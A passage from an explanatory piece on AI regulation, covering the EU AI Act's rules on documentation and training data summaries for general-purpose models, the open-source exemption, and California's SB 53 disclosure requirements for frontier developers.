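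The documentation that a developer provides to other companies must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, according to the text that activeMind.legal reproduces. The European Commission says this should also help those companies meet their own legal obligations. A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine, so it is legally accountable for this documentation in a way that it isn't for an ordinary model card.

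But the developer doesn't have to publish this documentation. A firm building a pharmacy app on the model can expect to receive it, while a researcher testing the model through a public API has no right to it. The Act requires the developer to publish only one document on this list, the training data summary. The summary may help a tester guess where a model is weak, but it doesn't list the model's limitations.

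Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a training data summary. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that the developer may not make money from the model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the AI Office bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

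A developer that publishes its source code and runs an API but keeps the weights private doesn't qualify either. It must therefore describe the model's limitations to companies that build on it, while a developer that releases a smaller model's weights may not have to describe them to anyone. This difference makes some sense because anyone can test open weights, but the weights don't include a record of what the developer left out of training or never tested.

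Some developers may document more than they have to. The Apertus team published a training data summary using the Commission's template and voluntarily published a document on transparency and copyright that follows the EU's code of practice. Xu and colleagues note that the team does not claim that either document satisfies any legal obligation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to far fewer models. According to Chae and colleagues, it requires developers to disclose safety risks for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A false statement about how well a model translates medicine labels would normally fall under ordinary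 consumer or contract law instead.
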